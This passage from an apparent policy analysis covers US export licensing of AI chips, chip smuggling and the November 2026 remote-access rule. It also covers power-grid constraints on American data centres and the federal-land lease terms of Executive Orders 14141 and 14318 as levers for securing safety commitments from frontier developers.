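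A month after Congress dropped the bill, the Bureau wrote much of it into the January 2026 terms for China. Those terms may not fully protect American buyers. The 50% cap counts every chip of that type shipped to American customers since it went on sale. If they had received two million H200s by the time of the application, China could have the equivalent of one million, even if all the American buyers were now waiting for Blackwell instead. The ban on delaying American orders is stronger because it covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, but it allows for "normal lead times", and in 2023 the normal wait for an H100 was eight months or more. It also relies on a certificate from Nvidia, which profits from sales to both countries. The term on production capacity covers only foundries, so a memory shortage would count only if it visibly delayed an American order.

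### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. From late 2023 exporters could not ship advanced chips to any country without a licence if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security had not spelled out whether this covered renting time on chips that stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the top importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The end of the diffusion rule added to the confusion. The Bureau did not make clear until May 2026 that it still required licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to GT Law's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

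The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its licence requirement for model weights. The Bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power. TechCrunch put this at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 1.4 kW a chip, they would draw about one megawatt. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

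The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Licences previously applied to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Companies based in the United States don't need a licence for the five new countries, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that monthly reports are required on what they receive.

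The rule gives Washington some control over chips after delivery, which a seller normally lacks. A foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs permission even for chips it already owns (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works much better on operators that need to keep buying chips than on those that have enough. The Bureau also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing, an example of the joint threats across separate economic relationships that Clayton and colleagues describe.

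The Bureau also claimed that its 2023 wording had always covered chips bought for a data centre that mainly served Chinese companies, and it advised firms that had read it differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A government that offers access in exchange for accepting its terms has reason to be careful with such claims, because buyers will value access less if they fear the terms will change retroactively.

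Smuggling is a harder problem because governments cannot attach conditions to smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of smuggling. The middle figure would be four times the number of chips that the US government later licensed for G42.

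Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" and said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator that the Justice Department is investigating. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still looking into it. Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after Megaspeed's side blocked some inspections.

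Licences depend on the exporter knowing its customers, and lawmakers doubted that Nvidia did. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, questioned Nvidia's general counsel and then said the company had probably had the controls of a video game chip maker. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He also testified that during his brief absence from the company in November, Vice President Vance had offered its board assurances that his return would not endanger national security. An administration that close to Nvidia may find it hard to threaten the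 company's sales.

Two bipartisan bills would tighten the system. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to report their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales to China, much as it has over arms sales. Neither had passed by the time Huang testified.

### What Washington obtained

The table groups the published terms by purpose. The diffusion rule's terms show only what the Biden administration asked for, because nobody ever had to meet them.

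| Episode | Diversion and security | Money | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Caps, security standards, reports on chips | None | Protection of model weights |
| Emirates, 2025 | Rules against diversion, reporting | Matching investment in US data centres | None published |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Larger investment pledge, not tied only to chips | None published |
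| China, H20 and H200 | No military users, customer checks, chip tests, limits on passing on weights | 15%, then 25% of sales | None |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for large-scale rental, customer checks, monthly reports | None | None |

The Trump administration could have asked Gulf buyers for model testing, since they wanted the chips badly and had no comparable supplier. It asked for investment instead and got it, which left less room for safety terms. The terms against diverting chips have some value for safety, because a government cannot supervise a developer whose chips it has lost track of, but they don't make the models themselves safer.

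### Data centres inside the United States

Export licensing does not apply to a developer that trains its models in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An American developer can put 100,000 Nvidia chips in a Texas data centre without applying to the Bureau, even when the chips come from Taiwan, because bringing them to the United States requires no licence. The Bureau therefore has no approval that it could make conditional on a safety test. But the President can set terms for data centres on federal land, as Biden did in the same month as the diffusion rule.

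The licence matters to American developers that want to build abroad. OpenAI planned to be the main customer of a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi, and advanced chips cannot go there without Washington's consent. In principle, the Bureau could have required outside audits of OpenAI before approving the chips. But OpenAI could have built in Texas without such terms, so it would have accepted them only if Abu Dhabi's advantages over Texas outweighed the burden. The main advantage was that the Emirates could supply power quickly. An American developer waiting years for a grid connection at home therefore has much more to lose from a refused licence than one with spare power.

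## The electricity shortage of 2025 and 2026

A company can build a data centre in about two years, but the transformers, power lines and power stations that feed it now take longer. Developers hardly noticed while the grid had spare capacity. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the large data centres which opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their electricity in 2022 and 2023, before most companies were looking for it. The report comes from SemiAnalysis, which has probably studied more of these projects than anyone else, but sells data on them and so profits from interest in them.

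American utilities had not planned for the surge in demand. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year on average for two decades, and that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Pandey and colleagues estimate that utilities and grid operators had received requests for roughly 1,000 GW by the end of 2025. Much of that was speculative. The utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, and 68% of it came from applicants who did not yet control a site. Developers file requests with several utilities at once, much as buyers over-ordered H100s in 2023. Each extra request slows the rest because engineers have to study it.

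### Lead times for power equipment

A grid operator has to balance supply and demand every second, so before it connects a very large customer it studies whether the new load could destabilise the network. In some places the network changes so fast that a study is out of date before the engineers finish it. If the local network is too weak, the utility has to order transformers, high-voltage breakers and sometimes new lines. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis paper, reports that utilities often then delay the connection. A utility might tell a data centre company that it can have 500 MW in 2027, then postpone the date to 2029. It usually pays little or no penalty.

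The United States is also short of power stations. Grid planners count only the output they can rely on from each one when supply is tightest. That is far below the maximum for solar farms, and for batteries too as more of them connect. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add about 15 GW of this reliable capacity a year for all customers, while new data centres alone add 21 GW of demand in 2026. They calculate that spare capacity will run out in 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has already fallen about 6.5 GW short of its reliability target in its capacity auction for 2027–28.

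The table lists the waits a developer faced. The first three rows come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues in June 2026, and the rest from Pandey and colleagues in December 2025.

| Item | Wait | Full cost per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 4 years (once about 18 months) | not given |
| Transformer for a power station | 3 to 4 years (once about 18 months) | not given |
| Complete gas-fired power station | at least 4 years (once about 2) | not given |
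| Turbine derived from a jet engine, 30 to 60 MW | 18 to 36 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Small industrial turbine, 5 to 50 MW | 12 to 36 months | $1,500 to $1,800 |
| Piston engine, 3 to 20 MW | 15 to 24 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cells | weeks to install after delivery | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Air pollution permit for on-site generation | a year or more, even in fast states | not given |

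Estimates of the wait for transformers vary. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Turbine waits have grown since the SemiAnalysis figures appeared. At the end of 2025, the three big makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the first free slots after 2030 as of September 2026.

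Gas turbine makers have been cautious about expanding because they remember the last boom, when GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 and orders then collapsed. Pandey and colleagues report that GE Vernova now promises 24 GW a year without enlarging its factories. Four companies make the West's turbine blades and vanes, and they would lose the most if they expanded and the demand from AI then disappeared.

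It is less clear how much the shortage has delayed data centres. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call such headlines overblown and expect 21 GW of new capacity that year. The two totals appear to count different things, so the dispute is partly about which announced projects were ever real.

### Chips waiting for power

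In a podcast conversation with Sam Altman in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his biggest problem was power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Otherwise, he said, he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as *The AI Revolution Hits a Power Problem* (2025) records. He was describing a risk, although people often cite the remark as proof that Microsoft had idle GPUs. He was also talking about finished buildings as much as electricity. In May 2024, Mark Zuckerberg had already named power as one of the biggest coming constraints, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin*.

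The shortage was mostly in the United States. Goldman Sachs warned that the US grid could choke the AI industry's growth, while Rui Ma, a specialist in Chinese technology, reported after touring China's AI hubs that people there took the availability of energy for granted (Fortune, 2025).

Nadella and Zuckerberg run companies that do many things besides training frontier models. Construction records give a little evidence about the frontier developers. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026, with six more American sites under construction, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. This doesn't show that electricity caused the gap between planned and running capacity. SemiAnalysis calculated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed about 200 MW of cooling equipment at a second Memphis site within six months, while the same job took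 Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, but xAI started with an existing warehouse.

Anthropic's arrangements show more clearly that powered sites were scarce. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic assembled 1.43 GW of data centres across five projects, all through a cloud company called Fluidstack. Each project's developer already had, or was close to having, a large power connection, permits, equipment and a construction crew. Anthropic could have bought empty land anywhere, but it went to several landlords at once because no single one had enough powered sites ready.

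### Power plants next to the data centre

Some developers built their own power plants rather than wait for a utility to connect them. These plants usually sit beside the data centre and use turbines, engines or fuel cells that run on natural gas. Some of these developers plan to stay off the grid permanently. Others use the plant as bridge power, which supplies the site until it is connected to the grid and then serves as backup.

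xAI showed that bridge power could work at scale. It powered its first Memphis data centre, Colossus, with truck-mounted turbines and engines, many of them rented, and had 100,000 GPUs running in four months. The swings in demand were harder than it expected. When thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, the load can jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the jumps.

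OpenAI and Oracle followed in October 2025 with an order for 2.3 GW of on-site gas generation at a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Pandey and colleagues call it the largest such order ever. By September 2026 the campus was about to open without any grid supply, powered by more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 MW each. It holds 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The rest of the generating capacity is for cooling on the hottest days and for backup when engines break down or need servicing.

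Other frontier developers have made similar plans. Holbrook and colleagues list over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation at Anthropic's main Texas campus, which Google is backing financially, and 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a Google campus, although Google had long been the most reluctant of the large companies to go off-grid. They count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. Companies paid billions to avoid waiting for the grid, which shows more convincingly than podcast remarks do that the wait was holding frontier developers back. Latitude Media also gives the connection queue as the reason OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing their own generation.

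Very little of that 75 GW is running. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American data centre capacity by the end of 2026. Lenders will not fund a project without a credible timetable, which the project cannot show until it has money for deposits. A project also needs skilled workers, transformers, a gas pipeline and an air permit.

Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had trouble with both its permits and its gas pipeline. Federal rules require a long review of any plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The developer split the turbines into two plants and offered to cap each just below that threshold, one of them at 248.9 tons. The state's environment department decided that it could not realistically enforce limits that tight, so the developer lowered both to 245. The applications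 drew 7,155 public comments and then faced a possible hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew them and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court froze the fuel cell application without ruling on its merits. The pipeline was due on 15 August 2026 but had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

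A developer that generates power on site therefore doesn't depend on the utility, but it still needs government approval. State or local officials issue the air permit, and the federal energy regulator has to approve the New Mexico pipeline. A pipeline that stays inside Texas generally needs only state approval, which is one reason so many of these projects are there.

### Was power really the tightest limit?

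According to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, Altman said in February that chips were the constraint at that moment but energy probably would be by 2027. The argument is that a developer short of electricity can turn to large turbines, small turbines, ship engines or converted diesel generators, but nothing can replace an advanced AI chip except another one, and TSMC makes about 90% of the leading-edge ones. A new factory costs $30 billion to $80 billion, takes three to five years to reach volume production, and needs another 12 to 18 months of engineering to get good yields. It also needs dozens of lithography machines from ASML, which ships about 50 a year worldwide.

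In *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, treats logic chips (the processors themselves), memory and power as separate bottlenecks. A memory shortage can hold up production on its own, as a packaging shortage did in 2023. No published figure for memory or packaging in 2026 is as clear as the one TSMC gave in 2023, so the case that they are bottlenecks rests more on reasoning about the supply chain than on counted orders. The Commerce Department evidently took the risk of shortages seriously when it wrote protections for American buyers into its H200 terms in January 2026.

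The rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 could reflect a shortage of chips, of powered buildings, or of both. The rent covers the chip and the building that powers and cools it, so a shortage of either would raise the rent. Telling these explanations apart would require the price of a new chip sold on its own and the rent of an empty, powered hall, and neither is public in useful detail.

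Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, agree that developers are waiting for the grid, but Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in an Epoch AI newsletter in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains the reasoning. Energy costs little compared with the chips it runs, so an operator willing to pay for the chips can probably also pay for the power, for instance from gas turbines. Data centres could also free up 76 GW of existing grid capacity by partly shutting down at peak times, which would cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

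The cost figures support Epoch AI's view. Investors lent $34.5 billion for the slightly more than 1 GW of Google chips that Anthropic is leasing, and its data centres required about $10.6 billion of project debt per GW, or roughly $45 billion per GW in total. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant for the same site would cost about $5 billion, or 11% more. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to frontier developers, so they may be able to outbid existing users of electricity.

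INFORMS's *AI's Energy Challenge* (2026) quotes the energy analyst Jon Gordon's objection that when the big cloud companies pay for new generation, it "doesn't get it online any faster". He is right about large power stations, but paying can bring small engines online faster because so many factories can make them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues admit that getting past the limits of GE Vernova and Siemens "proved far easier than many had feared", and the number of manufacturers with on-site orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Despite its money, though, OpenAI has not yet obtained a permit or a pipeline in New Mexico.

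Epoch AI's own researchers were more worried a year or two earlier. In April 2025 they thought companies would probably find the chips and capital for ever larger AI supercomputers but might run into power constraints by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That forecast was about single sites. A joint study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, found that training one leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, Modern Power Systems reports. Supplying 4 GW at one site is much harder than supplying it across ten, but Ostrovsky thinks companies could link several data centres by fibre-optic cable instead.

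Epoch AI's study of Anthropic is good evidence that capital is not the main bottleneck, at least for the leading developers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme, and lenders had put up nearly all of that sum by the summer of 2026. Some people in the industry do blame a lack of money, and The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck, citing Jensen Huang's estimate that 1 GW can cost as much as $50 billion.

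Timing explains much of the disagreement over whether the grid is the binding constraint. An engine takes 15 to 24 months to arrive and an air permit takes about a year, which fits within the two years needed to build a data centre. A developer that ordered engines when it bought the land therefore loses little time. A developer that relied on the utility, and learned in 2026 that its connection had been delayed from 2027 to 2029, can have a finished building full of chips and no electricity.

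The table gives a judgement for each year, for frontier developers rather than for all data centres.

| Year | Tightest input | Evidence | Who controlled it | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI chips, because of packaging | TSMC met about 80% of demand; OpenAI postponed products | TSMC set the supply, Nvidia the order of the queue | Firm |
| 2024 | AI chips, less severely | Shorter waits for most buyers, but developers of large models still short | Nvidia and TSMC | Fairly firm |
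| 2025 | Powered sites | Nadella's remarks; the 2.3 GW order for OpenAI's Texas campus | Utilities, grid operators, owners of sites already connected | Moderate, since on-site power offered a way round |
| 2026 | Powered sites and AI chips together | Turbines sold out past 2030; Altman on chips; higher H100 rents | TSMC, memory makers, utilities, engine makers | Weak, and it differs by developer |

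### What a faster grid connection is worth

Under the inequality in the first section, a developer will accept terms that cost less than the difference in value between access and its best alternative. The figures above allow an estimate of that difference for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment.

The value of starting a month earlier depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. Pandey and colleagues put the revenue of an AI cloud at $10 billion to $12 billion per GW a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*, which works backwards from Anthropic's announced contract with Google, suggests about $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW, or $10 billion per GW. At $12 billion per GW, a month's delay loses $1 billion per GW if the chips have arrived and stand idle. If the owner has not yet bought them, a delay also postpones their cost. Spreading about $35 billion of chips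 over five years costs $7 billion a year, which leaves $5 billion of the $12 billion, or about $0.4 billion a month.

A frontier developer selling its own models can earn much more. Holbrook and colleagues say that 1 GW used entirely to serve paying customers can bring in $100 billion a year, or more than $8 billion a month. Few developers average close to that, since they also need computing power for training and research. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and Patel put its capacity at 2 to 2.5 GW. That is roughly $20 billion a year per GW, or $1.7 billion a month. The calculation below uses $1 billion and $0.4 billion, so it is probably low for the leading developers.

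The extra cost of on-site generation is easier to estimate. The plant costs about $5 billion. If it later serves as backup for a grid connection, it replaces backup generators that would have cost about $1 billion, so the net extra cost is about $4 billion. Pandey and colleagues say that on-site electricity often costs much more than grid electricity, mainly because of the spare machines. Every extra cent per kilowatt-hour for fuel and maintenance adds about $88 million a year for each gigawatt the site draws, which is small enough to leave out here.

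Now suppose that the building will be ready in two years, and that the utility can connect it only two years after that, like the connection that slipped from 2027 to 2029. A government offers to have the connection ready when the building is. The developer's alternatives are to wait or to generate its own power. Let *m* be the value of a month, *w* the months it would otherwise wait for the grid, *K* the extra cost of on-site generation, and *d* the months by which the on-site plant would start later than the promised connection. The most that the government's terms can cost the developer is

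the smaller of *w* × *m* and *K* + *d* × *m*

If waiting were the only alternative, the limit would be 24 × $1 billion, or $24 billion. If the engines arrive in time, the limit is $4 billion, because no developer would accept terms that cost it more than a power plant. On-site generation therefore removes five-sixths of the government's leverage in this example.

The next table shows how the limit changes when generating equipment is hard to get. The resale row uses the only public price Holbrook and colleagues could find for a turbine slot bought from another customer. Including all costs, the buyer paid 46% more than the factory price. Applying that premium to the entire $5 billion plant overstates the effect, since only the turbine carries it.

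| On-site power | Limit if a month is worth $0.4 billion | Limit if a month is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives when the building is ready | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Available only at resale prices | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Arrives six months late | $6.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Cannot arrive before the grid connection | $9.6 billion | $24 billion |

A shortage of large turbines alone does not move a developer to the bottom row, because it can use piston engines instead. These cost about the same per kilowatt as small turbines, and their makers are expanding faster than the turbine makers. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the engines for the Shackelford County campus, expects to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The government's leverage would grow sixfold, at $1 billion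 a month, only if engines and fuel cells sold out as well. A delay would more likely come from a late permit or pipeline, and governments control both.

The real figure is below these limits for several reasons. Utilities miss their connection dates so often that a developer would probably order engines anyway, as insurance. Once it has paid for them, the grid connection is worth only the running costs it saves and the reliability it adds, and AI developers now accept lower reliability. Meta designs many of its AI data centres to run 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, compared with about six for the average American grid connection. A government that wants safety terms would have to make its offer before the developer orders engines, which in practice means around the time the developer chooses its site.

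The $4 billion limit is about a month of Anthropic's revenue at the May 2026 rate. Outside audits and better protection for model weights would probably cost less than that, but a rule that delayed a major model for several months might exceed the limit, especially if the state had already asked the developer to pay for new transmission lines.

The company that contracts for the electricity may not have an AI model to test. At Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's five projects, the developer TeraWulf owns the site and leases it to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. A state bargaining over the grid connection would therefore be negotiating with TeraWulf. It could insist that any tenant training large models accept outside testing, but that would make the site harder to lease, and Anthropic could rent elsewhere.

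A state could gain leverage by controlling on-site generation as well as the grid connection. If it could refuse an air permit for the engines, the developer in the example would have to wait for the grid, and the limit would rise from $4 billion to $24 billion. This works only if the developer cannot take its engines elsewhere. xAI's second Memphis data centre is in Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi state line. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site across the line in Southaven. Mississippi let the turbines run there as temporary units for up to 12 months without an air permit, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant.

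## Federal land offered on safety terms: Executive Order 14141

Utilities and state officials control most of what a developer needs to power a site, but the federal government owns large tracts of land, some of them close to high-voltage lines. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered such land to companies that would build data centres for frontier AI. In return, they had to protect model weights and let a government institute evaluate their models. These terms went further than the diffusion rule, published the next day, which required foreign buyers to guard model weights but not to submit models for testing.

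### Sites, deadlines and applications

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to each find at least three suitable sites by 28 February 2025, "if possible". It called for sites near transmission lines with unused capacity. The data centres had to be capable of developing a model that roughly matched or beat the best of its day, so the offer was aimed at frontier developers and the companies that build for them.

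The timetable was tight. The departments had to open a competition by 31 March, close it within 30 days, and announce winners by 30 June. Leases would set targets of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025) that such projects often take years just to obtain permits and break ground.

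Applicants had to describe their financing, construction plans, labour standards, proposed security measures and the frontier training they meant to do on the site. The government would therefore have learned about planned training runs before it signed a lease, much as in the first phase of Belfield's scheme. But safety and security measures were only one of at least 16 considerations the Secretaries had to weigh in choosing a winner.

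A winner could own the buildings and apply for the federal permits it needed, but the order required it to pay fair market value for the land.

### The lease terms

Section 4(h) of the order contains ten lease terms. The table groups them by purpose and shows what happened to each in the solicitations the Energy Department issued in autumn 2025, after President Trump revoked the order. The last column is based on law firms' summaries of those solicitations, discussed below.

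| Term in the January 2025 order | Purpose | Counterpart in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights | Safety | "Secure" infrastructure as a general aim |
| Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and model evaluations | Safety | None listed |
| Take part in recurring national-security assessments of models | Safety | None listed |
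| Offer the government access to those models at market rates or better | Government use | Applicants may offer computing power |
| Report investors, and limit those the Secretaries object to | National security | None listed |
| Obtain new clean power that matches demand hour by hour, and explore further clean sources | Climate | Preference for nuclear and geothermal, other sources allowed |
| Pay all costs, including market rent, environmental reviews and new transmission | Money | Kept in substance |
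| Plan to rent spare computing power to start-ups | Competition | None listed |
| Buy some American-made advanced chips, or plan to | Industrial policy | None listed |
| Aim to start building by January 2026 and finish by the end of 2027 | Speed | An "aggressive, yet achievable" timetable |

One lease term covered both the recurring assessments and the government's access to models, and the two clean-power duties were separate terms. Limits on investors don't count as safety commitments here because they don't make a model safer or let anyone outside the company check it, though they might keep a hostile state away from a developer's work.

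The security term was the strongest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards in consultation with the defence, energy and intelligence authorities. The Defense Secretary had a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on the department's sites, with penalties for violations. Those regulations had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the cloud security programme that the diffusion rule also relied on. The Energy Secretary would then impose much the same rules on Energy Department sites as far as the law allowed.

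The evaluation term covered more models but required less. A leaseholder had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on any model developed, acquired, modified, run or stored at the site. A model trained in Texas would have been covered if its developer then served customers from a federal site. But the order set no test that a model had to pass and no deadline for testing, and it gave the government no power to delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, so this term would have required little more of them, and the government would have gained little from them.

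The recurring assessments were narrower, since they covered national-security risks and only models developed on federal sites.

The order also required the terms only as far as the Secretaries judged them consistent with their authority and with "national defense, national security, or the public interest, as appropriate". A Secretary who thought that outside evaluation would slow American developers could have left it out without waiting for the President to revoke the order.

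The terms also applied to whoever signed the lease, and the data centre's owner did not have to be the company using it. A landlord could sign the agreement with the AI Safety Institute but would need its tenant's consent to let anyone examine the tenant's model. The order partly addressed this by requiring applicants to say who would do the training, whether themselves or a partner, so a Secretary could have refused a bid whose partner would not cooperate.

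A lease holds a developer to its promises better than an export licence does, because the government remains the developer's landlord for years. Agencies already have the power to lease land, so no new statute is needed. Eviction is a weak threat, though, because it would idle tens of billions of dollars of equipment and anger everyone who depends on it, perhaps including the government. A Secretary could more credibly threaten to fine the developer or to refuse it the next plot.

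### What the other terms did to the offer

A developer considering a federal site would compare it with private land in a state such as Texas, where it could put gas engines beside the data centre for a net extra cost of about $4 billion per gigawatt. The federal site therefore had to be worth taking even after the developer paid to meet all the order's requirements, of which the clean-power term was by far the most demanding.

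A gigawatt of constant demand uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. If solar panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, supplying that takes 4 GW of panels. If they run for ten hours a day, batteries must cover the other 14 hours, or 14 GWh, with no reserve for cloudy weather. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would need about 24,000 acres. Because clean generation would need land, the order also directed the Interior Department to find sites for it. A company could use geothermal or nuclear power instead, but new reactors could not have been ready by the end of 2027. Gas counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

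The power also had to be new and deliverable to the data centre, and the developer had to have enough of it when the data centre began operating. If the clean supply came late, the chips would sit idle at a cost of $1 billion a month for each gigawatt, or $6 billion for a six-month delay. The developer would then do better to buy gas engines in Texas, even if the safety terms cost it nothing. If the developer had not yet bought the chips, the delay would cost about $0.4 billion a month, or $2.4 billion over six months. That would leave $1.6 billion of the federal site's advantage to cover the extra cost of clean power, the safety terms and everything else in the lease.

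The safety terms were probably much cheaper. The evaluation agreement did not require a developer to hold back a model, so its direct cost would have been mostly staff time and some computing power. Security could have cost more, depending on which standards the agencies chose. Belfield thought in 2024 that no company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. But a frontier developer would have had to pay for some of this anyway to protect its weights for its own reasons.

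Biden could have offered a better trade by dropping the clean-power term and asking for more on safety, such as evaluation before release. But the order would then have lost much of its appeal to people who cared about the climate or electricity prices. His administration shared those goals, and a government with several goals tends to put all of them into the same lease. The January 2025 order did include safety terms, but it used most of the land's bargaining power to get other things.

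### The July 2025 order

All the deadlines fell after Biden left office. Gibson Dunn had suggested that AI infrastructure might be an area of common ground between the two administrations, and both did support building data centres. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 possible sites, but it asked companies for information rather than bids. It had not opened a competition or offered a lease on the order's terms by 23 July, when Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which revoked Biden's order after 190 days.

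The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, but none of its ten lease terms concerned diversity. The revocation also removed the safety terms. Officials might have dropped them anyway, since the administration had already revoked Biden's order on AI testing.

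The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand, and the factories and power equipment that supply them. Projects can qualify in several ways, for instance if the sponsor commits at least $500 million. Trump told agencies to speed up environmental reviews and offer suitable federal land. He also told the Commerce Department to launch financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

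The order contains no term on model testing or the protection of model weights. The Defense Department may lease land on military bases to support its "energy, workforce, and mission needs", subject to "security and force protection considerations". Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so this term protects the base from the data centre and its workers. It does not require the data centre's models to be protected from theft, although a fence and armed guards would help prevent it.

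Under Biden's order, developers would have paid for land and accepted safety terms. Trump's order offers land with the prospect of public money.

### The Energy Department's solicitations

The day after Trump signed the order, the Energy Department chose four of its 16 sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the former Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. It invited bids for them between September and November 2025.

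Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* covers all four solicitations. The Department of Energy would judge bids on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits. The developer would build, operate and eventually dismantle the project, and take the land "as is, where is", with any existing problems. The summary lists no requirement to test models or protect their weights. However, it does not describe every clause of the draft leases, such as the one attached to the department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) for Oak Ridge. Individual leases may therefore contain security duties that the summary omits, though the law firm would have been less likely to leave out a duty to submit models to a government institute.

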